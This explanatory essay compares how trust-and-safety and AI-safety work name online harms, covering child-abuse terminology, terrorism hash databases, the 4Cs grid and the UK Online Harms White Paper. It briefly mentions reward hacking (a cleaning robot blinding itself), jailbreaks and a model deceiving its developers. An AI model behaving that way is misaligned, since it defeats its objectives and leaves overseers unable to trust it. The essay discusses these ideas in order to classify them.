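# A Shared Typology of Online Harms for Trust and Safety and AI Safety

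## The two fields and the words they use

An online harm is an injury to a person, a group or a society that arises through an online service. Examples include an adult grooming a child in a game's chat, a pensioner losing savings to a fake investment site, and a false rumour keeping voters away from the polls. Companies, charities, regulators and researchers have drawn up many lists of such harms. A typology is a list whose categories are arranged in some order, and many authors call this a "taxonomy". People need a typology to count harms, compare two services or look for gaps in a safeguard.

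Two professions now write lists of harms. Trust and safety is the work of protecting users of an online service from harmful content, behaviour and people, and is mostly done inside companies. AI safety is research and practice to prevent AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. For years the two professions had little reason to read each other's work. Then chatbots and image generators began to produce the same kinds of scams, threats and abuse images that moderators had long been removing, and each profession already had its own words for them.

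### Who does the work, and on what

The term "trust and safety" comes from the US technology industry. *Current State of Trust and Safety* (Atlantic Council, 2023) dates it to the preceding fifteen years and says that no single definition holds for every audience. David Sullivan, who heads the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body, defined it in the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025) as dealing with unwanted content and behaviour on digital products. Volunteers were doing this work on bulletin boards in the 1980s, before the term existed, and it now goes on at any service where strangers can reach each other. Dating apps deal with intimate images, ride-hailing firms with assaults in cars, and search engines with fraudulent sites.

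A typical case starts when a user or software flags a post. The case joins a queue, a reviewer compares the post with the company's rules, and the company removes it, labels it, makes it harder to find or acts against the account. Other staff write the rules, investigate networks of accounts or answer the police. Nearly 1,400 people attended TrustCon, the profession's conference, in San Francisco in July 2026. Magid (2026) noted in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* that many of them now work on AI platforms. People in the profession tend to specialise by type of harm. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with 43 experts, whom they grouped into child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

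AI safety researchers work in AI companies, universities and government institutes. They study models, the trained programs inside chatbots and agents. They care about a model's outputs (what it produces) and its capabilities (what it could do if someone asked, or if nobody stopped it). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts with system evaluations, downstream impact and the risk of losing control of a system, then covers specifying, building and verifying one, and none of these headings is about posts or accounts.

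A third label, responsible AI, complicates the comparison. Kelley and colleagues use it for work on fairness, accountability and transparency throughout a system's life, along with technical safeguards against misuse. Sullivan described AI companies with three separate teams: AI safety people who think about catastrophe, responsible AI people who come from the study of biased automated decisions, and trust and safety people who monitor and enforce. He doubted that they talk to each other enough. Several people who complain about a gap between "AI" and trust and safety mean the responsible AI team, which is closer to trust and safety than the AI safety team is.

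### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a message that appears to come from a bank, then sends it to 50,000 people on a messaging app. Staff at the messaging company see accounts, messages and victims, while staff at the chatbot company see a prompt and an output that their model should have refused to write. To describe the case together, they need three words that people in both fields often use interchangeably.

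A hazard is a source or cause of possible harm. Harm is the damage that results when the hazard takes effect. Risk is the possibility of harm, weighed by how likely and how severe it is. Here the hazard is a chatbot that will write a convincing impersonation on request, and the harm is the money that recipients lose. If one in a thousand of the 50,000 recipients pays, and each loses $2,000, the expected loss is $100,000 across 50 victims. Multiplying is the simplest way to combine probability and severity, though the safety-engineering definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) requires only some combination of the two. If the messaging company installs a filter that stops nine messages in ten, the risk drops to $10,000, but the hazard is unchanged because the chatbot can still write equally convincing impersonations.

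Lists of harms go wrong when they mix causes, effects and severity ratings. Suppose one list contains *financial loss*, *distress* and *loss of privacy*, and another contains *impersonation*, *model fails to refuse*, *financial loss* and *high-severity fraud*. A clerk filing ten of these bank scams by their main damage would put all ten under *financial loss* in the first list. In the second, the clerk could correctly file them under *impersonation* or *model fails to refuse*, which are causes, under *financial loss*, which is an effect, or under *high-severity fraud*, which is a rating. One organisation could therefore report ten cases of financial loss and another none, from the same ten scams. A conversion table can't fix this afterwards, because the entries in the second list record different kinds of information.

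Published lists have this defect too. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of AI risks, classes a category such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" as a consequence, although it can equally be a cause. The paper therefore keeps two taxonomies, one for harms and one for sources of risk.

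Even people who set out to define these terms sometimes disagree. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows safety engineering and treats a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to produce harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, proposed in *Name it to tame it* that an "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a model writes a scam message and a filter catches it, the OECD would call that near miss a hazard, while a safety engineer would call it a hazardous event and keep "hazard" for the model's tendency to write such messages.

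What an analyst finds also depends on the size of harm they start from. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a definition of catastrophic harm, from work on the most capable AI models, that refers to "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". An analyst who looks for the causes of harm on that scale will never get to a $2,000 bank scam, while a moderator who starts from the scam may never consider a model that deceives its developers.

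### Typologies, glossaries and policies

A typology assigns each case to a category. It works if two people put the same case in the same category, and it lets them count cases, compare them and notice what is missing. A glossary only explains words, to keep people from misunderstanding each other, and its entries can overlap. The trust and safety industry published one in 2023. A content policy sets out what users may do and how staff should respond. The Atlantic Council explained that companies usually keep two versions, a short public one for users and a more detailed internal one that reviewers use to decide cases. The law, advertisers and the company's idea of its audience all shape the policy.

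A policy and a typology of harms are different things, but they are easy to confuse because both have headings like "bullying" and "hate speech". Ravi Iyer, who once counted violations as a data scientist at Meta, explained the difference in his conversation with Frazier and Sullivan. His team could get the hate speech figures quite low, partly because the company defined what counted, but users kept reporting harm that no rule described. If a classmate comments "nice sweater" under a girl's photograph, the comment breaks no policy, and only someone who knows the history can tell whether it is cruel. Iyer would rather ask users whether somebody has bullied them, which measures something different from a count of violations even when both are labeled "bullying".

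AI developers have blurred the line further. A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images by harm category, so that a company can filter what users send or what its AI produces. Neumann, Turk and Overdorf (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe how Meta's classifier Llama Guard takes a taxonomy as part of its input and labels posts "safe" or "unsafe". Whoever words a category therefore decides what the filter catches, so the typology acts as a policy, but without the exceptions and worked cases in a reviewer's manual. Neumann and colleagues warn that rules in a prompt cannot fully govern how a language model behaves. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) classes taxonomies as documentation that guides an assessment, not as a safety measure.

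### Why the vocabularies grew apart

Moderation developed inside companies, which kept their detailed rules private. Email and online shops attracted fraud and spam almost immediately, comment boxes brought harassment and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and each company coined terms for whatever its users complained about. The Atlantic Council described knowledge that stayed for years in small communities of practice within large firms, and noted that policymakers and campaigners discuss the same harms under other names, such as "platform accountability". The staff who knew the terms best were also badly placed to spread them. Interviews in *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?* found that they lack visibility, resources and authority.

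AI safety left a public paper trail. Its best-known early agenda is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of machine learning systems. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design went wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

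- The designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (a negative side effect), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot must tell a stray phone from a sweet wrapper without asking the owner each time (scalable oversight).
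- The objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot tries a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or takes habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

All five problems are causes of harm that nobody intends. A moderator's categories, such as fraud, harassment and extremism, instead start from something one person does to another. Amodei and colleagues gave deliberate harm one line in a list of related topics, under the heading "abuse", with a single reference to an open letter on autonomous weapons.

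Critics soon found the frame too narrow. Raji and Dobbe (2020), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for difficulties the taxonomy had left out. Khlaaf objected that safety engineers do not usually define safety as the prevention of accidental failures. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises, also widened the field to include monitoring and the safety of the larger setting in which a system runs, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

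The two vocabularies also differ because the fields act at different times. Trust and safety teams have mostly acted after a user flagged something or a legal request arrived, though Kelley and colleagues see a shift towards building safety into products from the start. AI developers do much of their testing before release, when there is no victim yet, so testers talk about what a model *could* do and use words like "capability" and "risk". A moderator is handling a complaint and talks about violations and offenders. In the bank example, the tester's exercise ends when the model writes the message, and the moderator's case begins after somebody has received it. There is little study of what happens in between. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises pre-release tests that stop once harmful content appears and rarely check how much the same person could have done with an ordinary web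 search.

Law helped set the early priorities of content moderation. According to the Atlantic Council, these included terrorism and child sexual abuse partly because both were already crimes offline in most countries, so companies and governments could agree on what they were looking for. They had no such agreement on hate speech. Legal duties also gave moderators fixed routines, such as reporting child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received over 20 million reports from companies in 2024. Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that the whole field is now turning from a broad concern with healthy online spaces towards compliance. If they are right, more of the field's vocabulary will come from statutes.

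People who train models tend to lack that legal schooling. Callegari (2024), in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, described a team that assembles a dataset without knowing the established protocols for illegal content, and engineers who have never written a policy or dealt with a regulator. Moderators, in turn, tend to know little about how models are trained, and few have had to explain what a reward function is.

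### Words that pair up and words that mislead

Some terms have a rough counterpart across the divide.

| Trust and safety | AI safety | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Misuse | Abuse usually has a target on or near the service; misuse needs only a person who turns a model to a harmful end |
| Violation | Unsafe output | A person breaks a rule; a model produces something |
| Evasion | Jailbreak | A scammer disguises content to escape detection; a user words a prompt to get past a model's safeguards |
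| Enforcement | Mitigation | The company acts on a post or an account; the developer filters or retrains a model |
| User report | Evaluation result | Somebody says what happened to them; a tester records what a system did |

The terms in each pair match only loosely. Amodei and colleagues used "misuse" to define "abuse" and distinguished both from "security". In their terms, a criminal who fools somebody else's face-recognition system creates a security problem, while one who attacks with a system they own creates an abuse problem. A moderator would probably call both cases abuse.

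Words that both fields use cause more confusion than words only one field uses, because people are less likely to ask what they mean. A minor example is "policy", which to a moderator means a document with rules. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a system learns from rewards, it means the system's way of choosing its next action. The 2016 agenda uses the word in this second sense when it compares an agent's behaviour with more passive behaviour, and elsewhere uses it to mean public policy.

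The word "safety" poses a more serious problem. Some AI researchers use it for the prevention of accidents, and others for alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals that people intend. In hospitals and power stations, the word has long meant the absence of harm to people or the environment. Engineers there often distinguish safety from security, which deals with deliberate attack. Applied strictly, that distinction would exclude most trust and safety work from safety, because it deals with deliberate acts such as scams and harassment.

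"Red teaming" came to AI from the military and cybersecurity, where a team plays the enemy. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and adds that AI red teams often look for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour in a model. Trust and safety staff do related work when they assess how fraudsters could exploit a new feature before its launch, but they examine accounts, payments and contact between users. "We red-teamed it for child safety" can therefore mean that someone typed hostile prompts into a model or checked whether an adult stranger could message a twelve-year-old. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) cautions that AI red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have been in the news.

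### How practitioners describe the gap

People who know both fields have been saying for some time that people in the two fields talk past each other. At a TrustCon session in July 2024 titled "Trust & Safety x Responsible AI: Bridging the Gap", Dave Willner of Stanford said that contacts had grown but serious gaps in safety practice remained. Callegari, who reported on the session, called for a unified terminology. She leads the World Economic Forum coalition that had published its own typology of online harms.

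The fullest account came from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Over 45 experts matched harms with technical safeguards and looked for missing tools. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), attribute the disconnect between the fields to differences in terminology and in frameworks for harm and risk, and to organisational, educational and cultural silos. According to the paper, trust and safety protects users from harmful people, behaviour and content, while AI risk frameworks also protect the AI system itself, which malicious users may attack.

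François and colleagues let practical needs override a tidy scheme when they listed "child safety" separately from "content safety", because in many jurisdictions it is illegal to possess, share or distribute CSAM. An engineer can test a hate speech filter by collecting examples of hate speech, but collecting CSAM to test a filter may be a crime. The effects showed in the group's survey of tools, which found hardly any datasets dedicated to child safety, no open benchmark (a standard test) for it alone, and filters that mostly match digital fingerprints of known images and so miss new or synthetic ones. Yet "child sexual exploitation" also appears among the examples under content safety, so the scheme classifies the same harm both by how testers may lawfully handle it and by what it is.

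The convening is limited evidence that the two fields are estranged. It was about open AI models, which developers publish for others to use and alter, and its organisers had declared their belief that openness helps safety. Most of the named participants came from AI companies, research groups and open-source organisations. Willner also attended, so the reports from TrustCon and San Francisco are not wholly independent. François and colleagues asserted the disconnect in their introduction but did not measure it, and nobody compared how the two groups labelled the same cases. They did admit that the existing taxonomies they started from probably overrepresent the views of AI developers.

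Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, argued from the moderation side that many AI safety problems closely resemble ones that trust and safety staff spent two decades learning to handle, but that the two communities discuss them separately. She had worked on platform safety at TikTok and on human rights at the Council of Europe before joining a French AI safety centre. She compared the outcry over chatbots that flirted with minors to the "techlash" of 2018, when the public turned against social media companies, and recalled that those companies took years to set up a way to share data on terrorist content. She advised AI developers to include other kinds of expert on the safety team, design for safety from the beginning, disclose failures, prepare for unintended consequences and involve the people a product may hurt.

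This argument is an experienced practitioner's analogy, and it is strongest where a chatbot is a consumer product used by a child. The lessons are about how to organise the work, so they would help two teams to meet but not to choose which words to use. Vykhrest also conceded that frontier models, the most capable ones, raise new technical problems of alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and autonomous action. Moderation has no ready terms for those problems. Its categories are built around somebody who posted, sent or sold something, and there may be no such person when an AI agent pursues a wrong goal on its own.

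## Early shared terms for child abuse and terrorism, before 2019

Companies, police forces and charities needed common terms for child sexual abuse and terrorism long before chatbots arrived. The same video can appear on dozens of services in as many countries, and nobody can remove it from all of them unless staff in different organisations agree on what it is. Agreement went much further in child protection, whose preferred terms now appear in a United Nations treaty. Companies that work against terrorism still rely on a set of inclusion rules because governments never agreed on a definition.

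### From "child pornography" to "child sexual abuse material"

The term "child pornography" appears in a UN protocol of 2000, Council of Europe conventions of 2001 and 2007, and an EU directive of 2011. Greijer and Doek (2025), in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, explain why people who work with victims came to reject it. Pornography mostly depicts consenting adults and is often legal, so the term suggests that the child consented. Pornography is also increasingly ordinary, which makes the abuse sound less serious. Police forces in many countries moved away from the term because they treated the pictures as evidence of a crime. In March 2015, the European Parliament called "child sexual abuse material" the correct expression.

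In the term "child sexual abuse material", "material" covers sound recordings and written stories, which "images" would leave out. Without "sexual", the phrase could mean a film of a beating. A wider term, "child sexual exploitation material", also covers pictures that sexualise a child without showing abuse. Greijer and Doek give the example of a family photograph of a small child in a bikini that ends up on a forum for people with a sexual interest in children. Police would file the photograph as exploitation material there, but it is harmless in the family album, so a classifier given only the picture cannot distinguish the two cases.

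By 2014, UN bodies, charities and police agencies used different words for the same crimes and sometimes the same word for different ones. That September, ECPAT International, a network of organisations against the sexual exploitation of children, brought these groups together in a working group led by Jaap Doek, a former chair of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The members deliberated for 18 months, according to the Luxembourg news outlet Delano, and consulted specialists who worked in English, French and Spanish. On 28 January 2016 they met in Luxembourg and adopted what became known as the Luxembourg guidelines. ECPAT's Luxembourg branch paid for the drafting, and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, welcomed the result, according to Infogreen's *Luxembourg*.

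The group included a term if a treaty defined it, if practitioners used it often, if it caused confusion about a child's rights, or if it spread a harmful stereotype. It left out most slang, which changes quickly and differs from place to place. Each entry starts with the legal definitions, discusses how people use the term, and ends with a recommendation. Each term also has a circle that shows its rating. The circles differed in their filling in the 2016 edition, as ECPAT's *Summary/overview of the Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children* (2018) shows, and they differ in colour in the second edition.

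| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | People generally agree on the meaning, or the term does not harm the child | "child", "child sexual abuse material" |
| Orange | People disagree about whether or how to use the term | "minor", "self-generated sexual content" |
| Red | Avoid the term | "child erotica" |

The colours rate words, not how serious an act is. "Minor" is orange because the age of majority varies between countries. "Self-generated" is orange because it can shift blame onto the child, and several children have faced criminal charges for sending a sexual picture of themselves to someone they knew. The guidelines are a glossary, so entries can overlap. Abuse material is a subset of exploitation material, and Greijer and Doek admit that agencies often use the two terms interchangeably.

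In the second edition, published in March 2025, Greijer and Doek place "AI generated child sexual abuse material" under digitally generated material, together with cartoons and altered photographs, and rate the broader term orange. They advise against "virtual child pornography" because "virtual" suggests that nothing real happened. A generated picture may use a real child's face, and offenders use such pictures to groom other children. Police may also mistake a photograph of a real child for a synthetic one and never look for the victim.

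Countries agree less on the law. Of the 48 states that had ratified the Council of Europe's 2007 convention, only three had opted out of criminalising the production and possession of realistic images of children who do not exist. But the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban in 2002 because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by exploiting real children.

### Grading images and matching files

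A hotline takes public reports of suspected child abuse material, checks whether the material is illegal and gets it removed if so. Its analysts need more than a name for the whole category because they have to describe how severe an image is. Courts need to pass a proportionate sentence, and a company warned about a file wants to know whether it is illegal where the company operates.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, sorts illegal material into three grades. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* defines Category A as penetrative sexual activity, sadism or sexual activity with an animal, Category B as other sexual activity, and Category C as indecent material that fits neither. Courts in England and Wales use the same letters under the Sentencing Council's *Sexual Offences Definitive Guideline*, in effect since 1 April 2014. A year earlier, Britain's police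 centre for child exploitation was still using a five-step scale.

Grading by severity shows differences that the single label "AI-generated abuse material" would hide. IWF analysts found 3,443 criminal AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, and put 65% of them in Category A, the most severe, compared with 43% of other videos. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts 64% of AI-generated still images in Category C, the least severe. These figures describe what reached one hotline, which may differ from what is in circulation.

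After analysts grade a file, they use a hash so that other people can recognise it without looking at it again. A hash is a number that software computes from a file to identify it. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the number. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds files that look alike, such as a resized copy. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Police in 72 countries have access to a shared INTERPOL database of more than six million files, according to INTERPOL's *Innovation*.

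However, a British Category C image may be legal abroad, so a foreign company can learn little about its own legal position from a hash's British grade. INTERPOL addressed this with Baseline, a standard meant to cover only what every country bans. The material must show a real child who appears to be under 13, and it must either show the child taking part in or witnessing sexual activity or focus clearly on the child's genital or anal area. INHOPE's *What is Baseline?* describes it as a de facto international standard for material that is illegal in any country. According to INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content*, INTERPOL uses Baseline to decide what to block and gives internet providers a "Worst of" list of web domains. Baseline is narrow because it covers only what countries agree on. It leaves out older teenagers. It also excludes animated or rendered children, which on a strict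 reading would include wholly AI-generated ones.

INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, tried the opposite approach. Its *What is the Universal Classification Schema?* describes a set of labels for what an image shows, which an analyst can apply without deciding whether the image is illegal. Some labels record severity, some help investigators find the victim, and some describe the people shown, for statistics and for training detection software. Analysts build a core dataset with every possible combination of labels. Hotlines and police in each country then classify the same files under their own law. Comparing the two classifications gives each country a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme onto those of another.

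Under INHOPE's Universal Classification Schema, an analyst in one country can label an image of a sixteen-year-old, and a colleague abroad can look up whether that combination of labels is illegal in their own country. Neither has to accept the other's law, which makes this approach more promising for a shared typology than seeking one definition that everybody will accept. The schema also needs updating. INHOPE released a third version in June 2025, and *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema* presents it as a response to new AI models, encryption and regulation. *Global Standard Project* lists easier hash sharing and less exposure for investigators among its aims. Whether the labels achieve these aims depends on how often two analysts choose the same ones, which outsiders cannot easily check because INHOPE supplies the schema only on request.

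### Terrorism without a definition

Governments have no common legal definition of terrorism. They have been negotiating a general UN convention since 2000, and they disagree most about whether the term should cover people who fight a foreign occupation and a state's own armed forces. A government that supports an armed movement abroad has little reason to sign a treaty that would make the movement's members criminals. The nearest substitute is Security Council Resolution 1566 of 2004, which describes criminal acts intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages in order to spread terror or put pressure on a government.

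Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 and had to work without a definition of terrorism. They used the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List of people and organisations instead. The forum's shared hash database originally covered only images and videos from entities on that list, so moderators could judge a video by who had made it without having to define terrorism.

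When a member company finds such a video, it can add its hash with labels for the type of content, the entity behind it and the behaviour involved. Other members check their own services for matches and can record that they disagree with a label. GIFCT says it does not tell members how to use the hashes or how to moderate, so companies with different content policies can share a category. One company may delete every match while another allows a news report that contains the same footage.

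The list failed badly in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live. No sanctioned organisation had made the video. GIFCT widened its rules that year to cover footage by attackers, and after a review in 2021 it added their manifestos and links to terrorist content. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a hash qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

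- An entity on the UN list produced the content.
- A perpetrator or accomplice produced it, and the attack led GIFCT to activate its incident response.
- It fits a behavioural category: attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications, or web addresses from the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, a separate alert service.

Critics had argued that the UN list favours some ideologies over others. The Council's terrorism listings grew out of sanctions against Al-Qaida and the Taliban, and the Council never drew up a comparable list of white supremacist groups. Under the original rule, an Islamic State recruitment video qualified because of who made it, while a very similar video from a neo-Nazi cell did not. GNET (2021), the forum's own academic research network, published the objection that relying on the list creates "systemic bias" by neglecting violent extremism, although countering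 it is half of GIFCT's mission. The same analysis called the UN definition ambiguous and pointed out that it covers only people who have already acted, which excludes groups that only promote violence.

The objection is sound, and GIFCT largely accepts it. It says that a wider taxonomy helps address the bias towards focusing on Islamist extremism, though it sees that bias in the counterterrorism field as a whole. But the list has the advantage that an outside body with legal authority decides who is on it, and every step away from it leaves more to the judgement of company staff. Experts had proposed several alternatives in the forum's review, GIFCT (2021), including a matrix that treats extremism as a continuum. GIFCT chose additions that a reviewer can recognise fairly easily, such as manifestos. A continuum would be awkward to use with a database that either includes a file or doesn't.

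In 2025 the forum turned to AI. Its working group's report, GIFCT (2025), describes nine ways terrorists could use AI systems and sorts them into mobilisation, radicalisation and recruitment. Mobilisation includes looking up weapons or tactics, radicalisation includes chatbots that imitate extremists, and recruitment includes analysing audiences to find vulnerable people. The group rated each threat's likelihood and impact in a matrix. It judged planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons less likely than other kinds of attack planning but more damaging. It based the ratings on expert judgement, discussion and known cases, including attacks in Las Vegas and in Pirkkala, Finland, where the attackers reportedly used AI to plan.

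The group also mapped safeguards and their gaps, including red teaming before launch, prompt filters and user reports. One entry is "detection and removal of violative outputs", which combines the content moderator's term "violative" with the AI developer's term "outputs". GIFCT plans to give members an online portal with tagged incident data and common test scenarios, so that developers can compare their evaluations. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute took part in that year's working groups.

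None of this adds a new kind of entry to the database, and it is hard to see how it could. GIFCT distinguishes terrorist content from terrorist activity, which may leave no content behind. If someone plans an attack with a chatbot, other companies are unlikely to hold a copy of the conversation, so a hash of it would have nothing to match. Hashes help against propaganda, but to address planning, GIFCT has had to start from what a person does with a system, which is also how AI developers approach misuse.

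### Content, contact, conduct and contract

Around 2009, public debate about children online centred on pornography, grooming and cyberbullying, and policymakers kept asking researchers which risks they meant. EU Kids Online, a European research network, responded with a grid of risks. Its columns described the child's role as receiving content, taking part in contact that an adult had started, or engaging in conduct with other children. Its rows described the nature of the risk as aggressive, sexual, commercial or related to values. *The 4Cs* (Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) reports that the network and a sister project have since surveyed some 40,000 children in more than 35 countries.

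Most organisations that adopted the scheme kept the columns but dropped the rows. Commercial risk was a row, with examples such as embedded marketing and gambling, so it was largely overlooked. Livingstone and Stoilova made it a fourth column, which they called "contract" rather than "commercial" because public bodies process children's data too. A child who installs an app accepts terms she cannot understand, and sometimes a school or a parent accepts them for her.

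In October 2020 they had tested the idea in a workshop with 125 members of hotline and internet-safety networks. The participants supported the fourth column. Some also wanted a fifth, such as "criminal", but the group left that to each country because laws differ. Better Internet for Kids (2025), an EU-backed programme, publishes a version with several examples in every cell. The table below gives one example from each.

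| Nature of the risk | Content (the child sees or hears it) | Contact (an adult approaches the child) | Conduct (children deal with each other) | Contract (a business or other provider uses the child) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Gory images | Stalking | Bullying | Identity theft |
| Sexual | Pornography | Grooming | Unwanted sexual messages | Sextortion |
| Values | Disinformation | Extremist recruitment | Self-harm communities | Persuasive design |

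Risks to privacy, to health and of discrimination can occur in any column, so the grid lists them separately as cross-cutting.

Because the columns record the child's position, one kind of harm can fall under several of them. A child who comes across illegal pornography faces a content risk. If an adult makes or shares abuse material of that child, it is a contact risk, and if somebody streams the abuse, it is a contract risk. Livingstone and Stoilova's definitions put sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, under contact, while the Better Internet for Kids grid puts it under contract. The workshop participants had asked for categories that do not overlap, but they also wanted room for "hybrid threats" that belong in more than one.

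Chatbots fit these categories poorly. A companion chatbot that flirts with a twelve-year-old has no obvious place, because contact risks involve an adult and conduct risks usually involve other children. A parent would probably call the flirting a contact risk. The 2021 definitions mention automated processing, but under contract risks, where the concern is exploitation by a business.

### Why some terms held

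The four Cs spread widely, but not everyone uses the same four. Livingstone and Stoilova traced the original three to UNICEF, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, and the World Economic Forum later included content, contact and conduct in its typology. The OECD's fourth C is "consumer", while the statutory guidance for schools in England uses "commerce", as Govender explains in *The 4 Cs of online safety*. Livingstone and Stoilova found no such classification in the work of ECPAT or INTERPOL. Police start from a file and need to know whether it is illegal, which the child's role does not determine.

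INHOPE's labels and GIFCT's inclusion rules are precise largely because they support file matching. If a hotline labels an image wrongly, it passes the mistake on to everyone who relies on its hash, so its partners have a reason to object. By contrast, two schools can disagree about whether gambling is a conduct risk or a commerce risk with little effect on their lessons.

Having a task and staff to maintain the rules can't explain everything, because GIFCT has both and its categories are still contested. It lacks a prohibition that states share. Almost every government bans sexual images of young children, and the remaining disagreements are about edge cases, such as drawings or older teenagers, which analysts can label. With terrorism, governments disagree about the central cases. Companies borrowed a prohibition from the Security Council's list, and took on the Council's political priorities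 with it.

Shared terms also need someone to maintain them. ECPAT and three partner organisations began revising the Luxembourg guidelines in 2023, enlarged the working group and consulted survivors about language that blames victims. A named custodian owns and manages INHOPE's schema under INHOPE's *Terms of Use Universal Classification Schema*. The four Cs have no comparable custodian, which may be why the last C has several names.

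The child-protection terms gradually gained official use. The UN removed "child pornography" from the title of its special rapporteur in 2023, after a 2017 change to the title had kept the phrase. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses "child sexual abuse or child sexual exploitation material". Greijer and Doek, who list these changes, wrote the guidelines, so they naturally see their influence, but the European Commission also cited the guidelines when it proposed new wording for EU law in 2024. Older treaties and many national laws still use "child pornography".

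These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and horror at the abuse of children probably made every step easier. Much of trust and safety lacked these advantages. Companies were reluctant to compare their rules openly, partly because they feared teaching offenders how to evade them. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan recall in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* that the field as a whole still had no accepted glossary when the industry set out to write one.

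## Regulators and researchers list online harms, 2019 to 2022

Hotlines and police had already worked against child abuse online. In April 2019 the UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) set out planned legislation on online harms in general, from terrorist videos to excessive screen time. Ministers proposed a statutory duty of care that would require any company that let users share content or interact to protect them from harm. A regulator would write codes of practice and fine companies that failed in this duty. Ministers wrote that no country had yet tried to deal with such a range of harms in a single system.

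### The White Paper's table

The government sorted the harms into three columns.

| Column | Entries |
|---|---|
| Harms with a clear definition | Sexual abuse and exploitation of children; sexting by under-18s; revenge pornography and extreme pornography; terrorism; hate crime and incitement of violence; cyberstalking and harassment; helping or encouraging someone to kill themselves; modern slavery and organised immigration crime; illegal sales, for example of drugs or weapons; illegal uploads from prisons |
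| Harms with a less clear definition | Disinformation; extremism; violent content; trolling and cyberbullying; intimidation and coercive behaviour; advocacy of self-harm or of female genital mutilation |
| Underage exposure to legal content | Children accessing pornography; children accessing inappropriate material, including under-13s on social media, under-18s on dating apps, and excessive screen time |

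The first two columns sort harms by how clearly they are defined, while the third sorts them by the age of the person exposed. The Home Office's *Online Harms White Paper factsheet* (2019) headed the same two columns "clear legal definition" and "less clear legal definition", which is a narrower test because people can agree on what a harm is without a law against it. The two lists also differ by one entry, with contempt of court in the factsheet and uploads from prisons in the White Paper.

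Ministers also excluded harms that other parts of government already handled, such as harms to companies, breaches of data protection law, hacking and anything on the dark web. The division of work between government departments explains these exclusions better than any theory of harm does. If a man broke into his former partner's account and published her intimate photographs, the scope covered the publication but not the break-in. The table also has no entry for fraud, such as a fake investment site that takes a pensioner's savings.

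### "Legal but harmful"

Much of the middle column was lawful between adults, and people came to call such material "legal but harmful". Ministers argued that it could still do serious damage, particularly to children and other vulnerable users. They also pointed to gaps in regulation, since the same programme fell under different rules on broadcast television, on demand and on a video-sharing site. They deliberately kept the list open because they feared that a fixed one would delay action on new kinds of harm.

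Taylor Wessing (2019), a law firm, objected that the government had offered a non-exhaustive list instead of a definition of "harmful", and had left many important decisions to the regulator or to further consultation. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019), in *The Online Harms White Paper*, their response for the Carnegie UK Trust, called the proposals a significant step but found that parts of them read more like a Green Paper, a document a government issues to ask questions.

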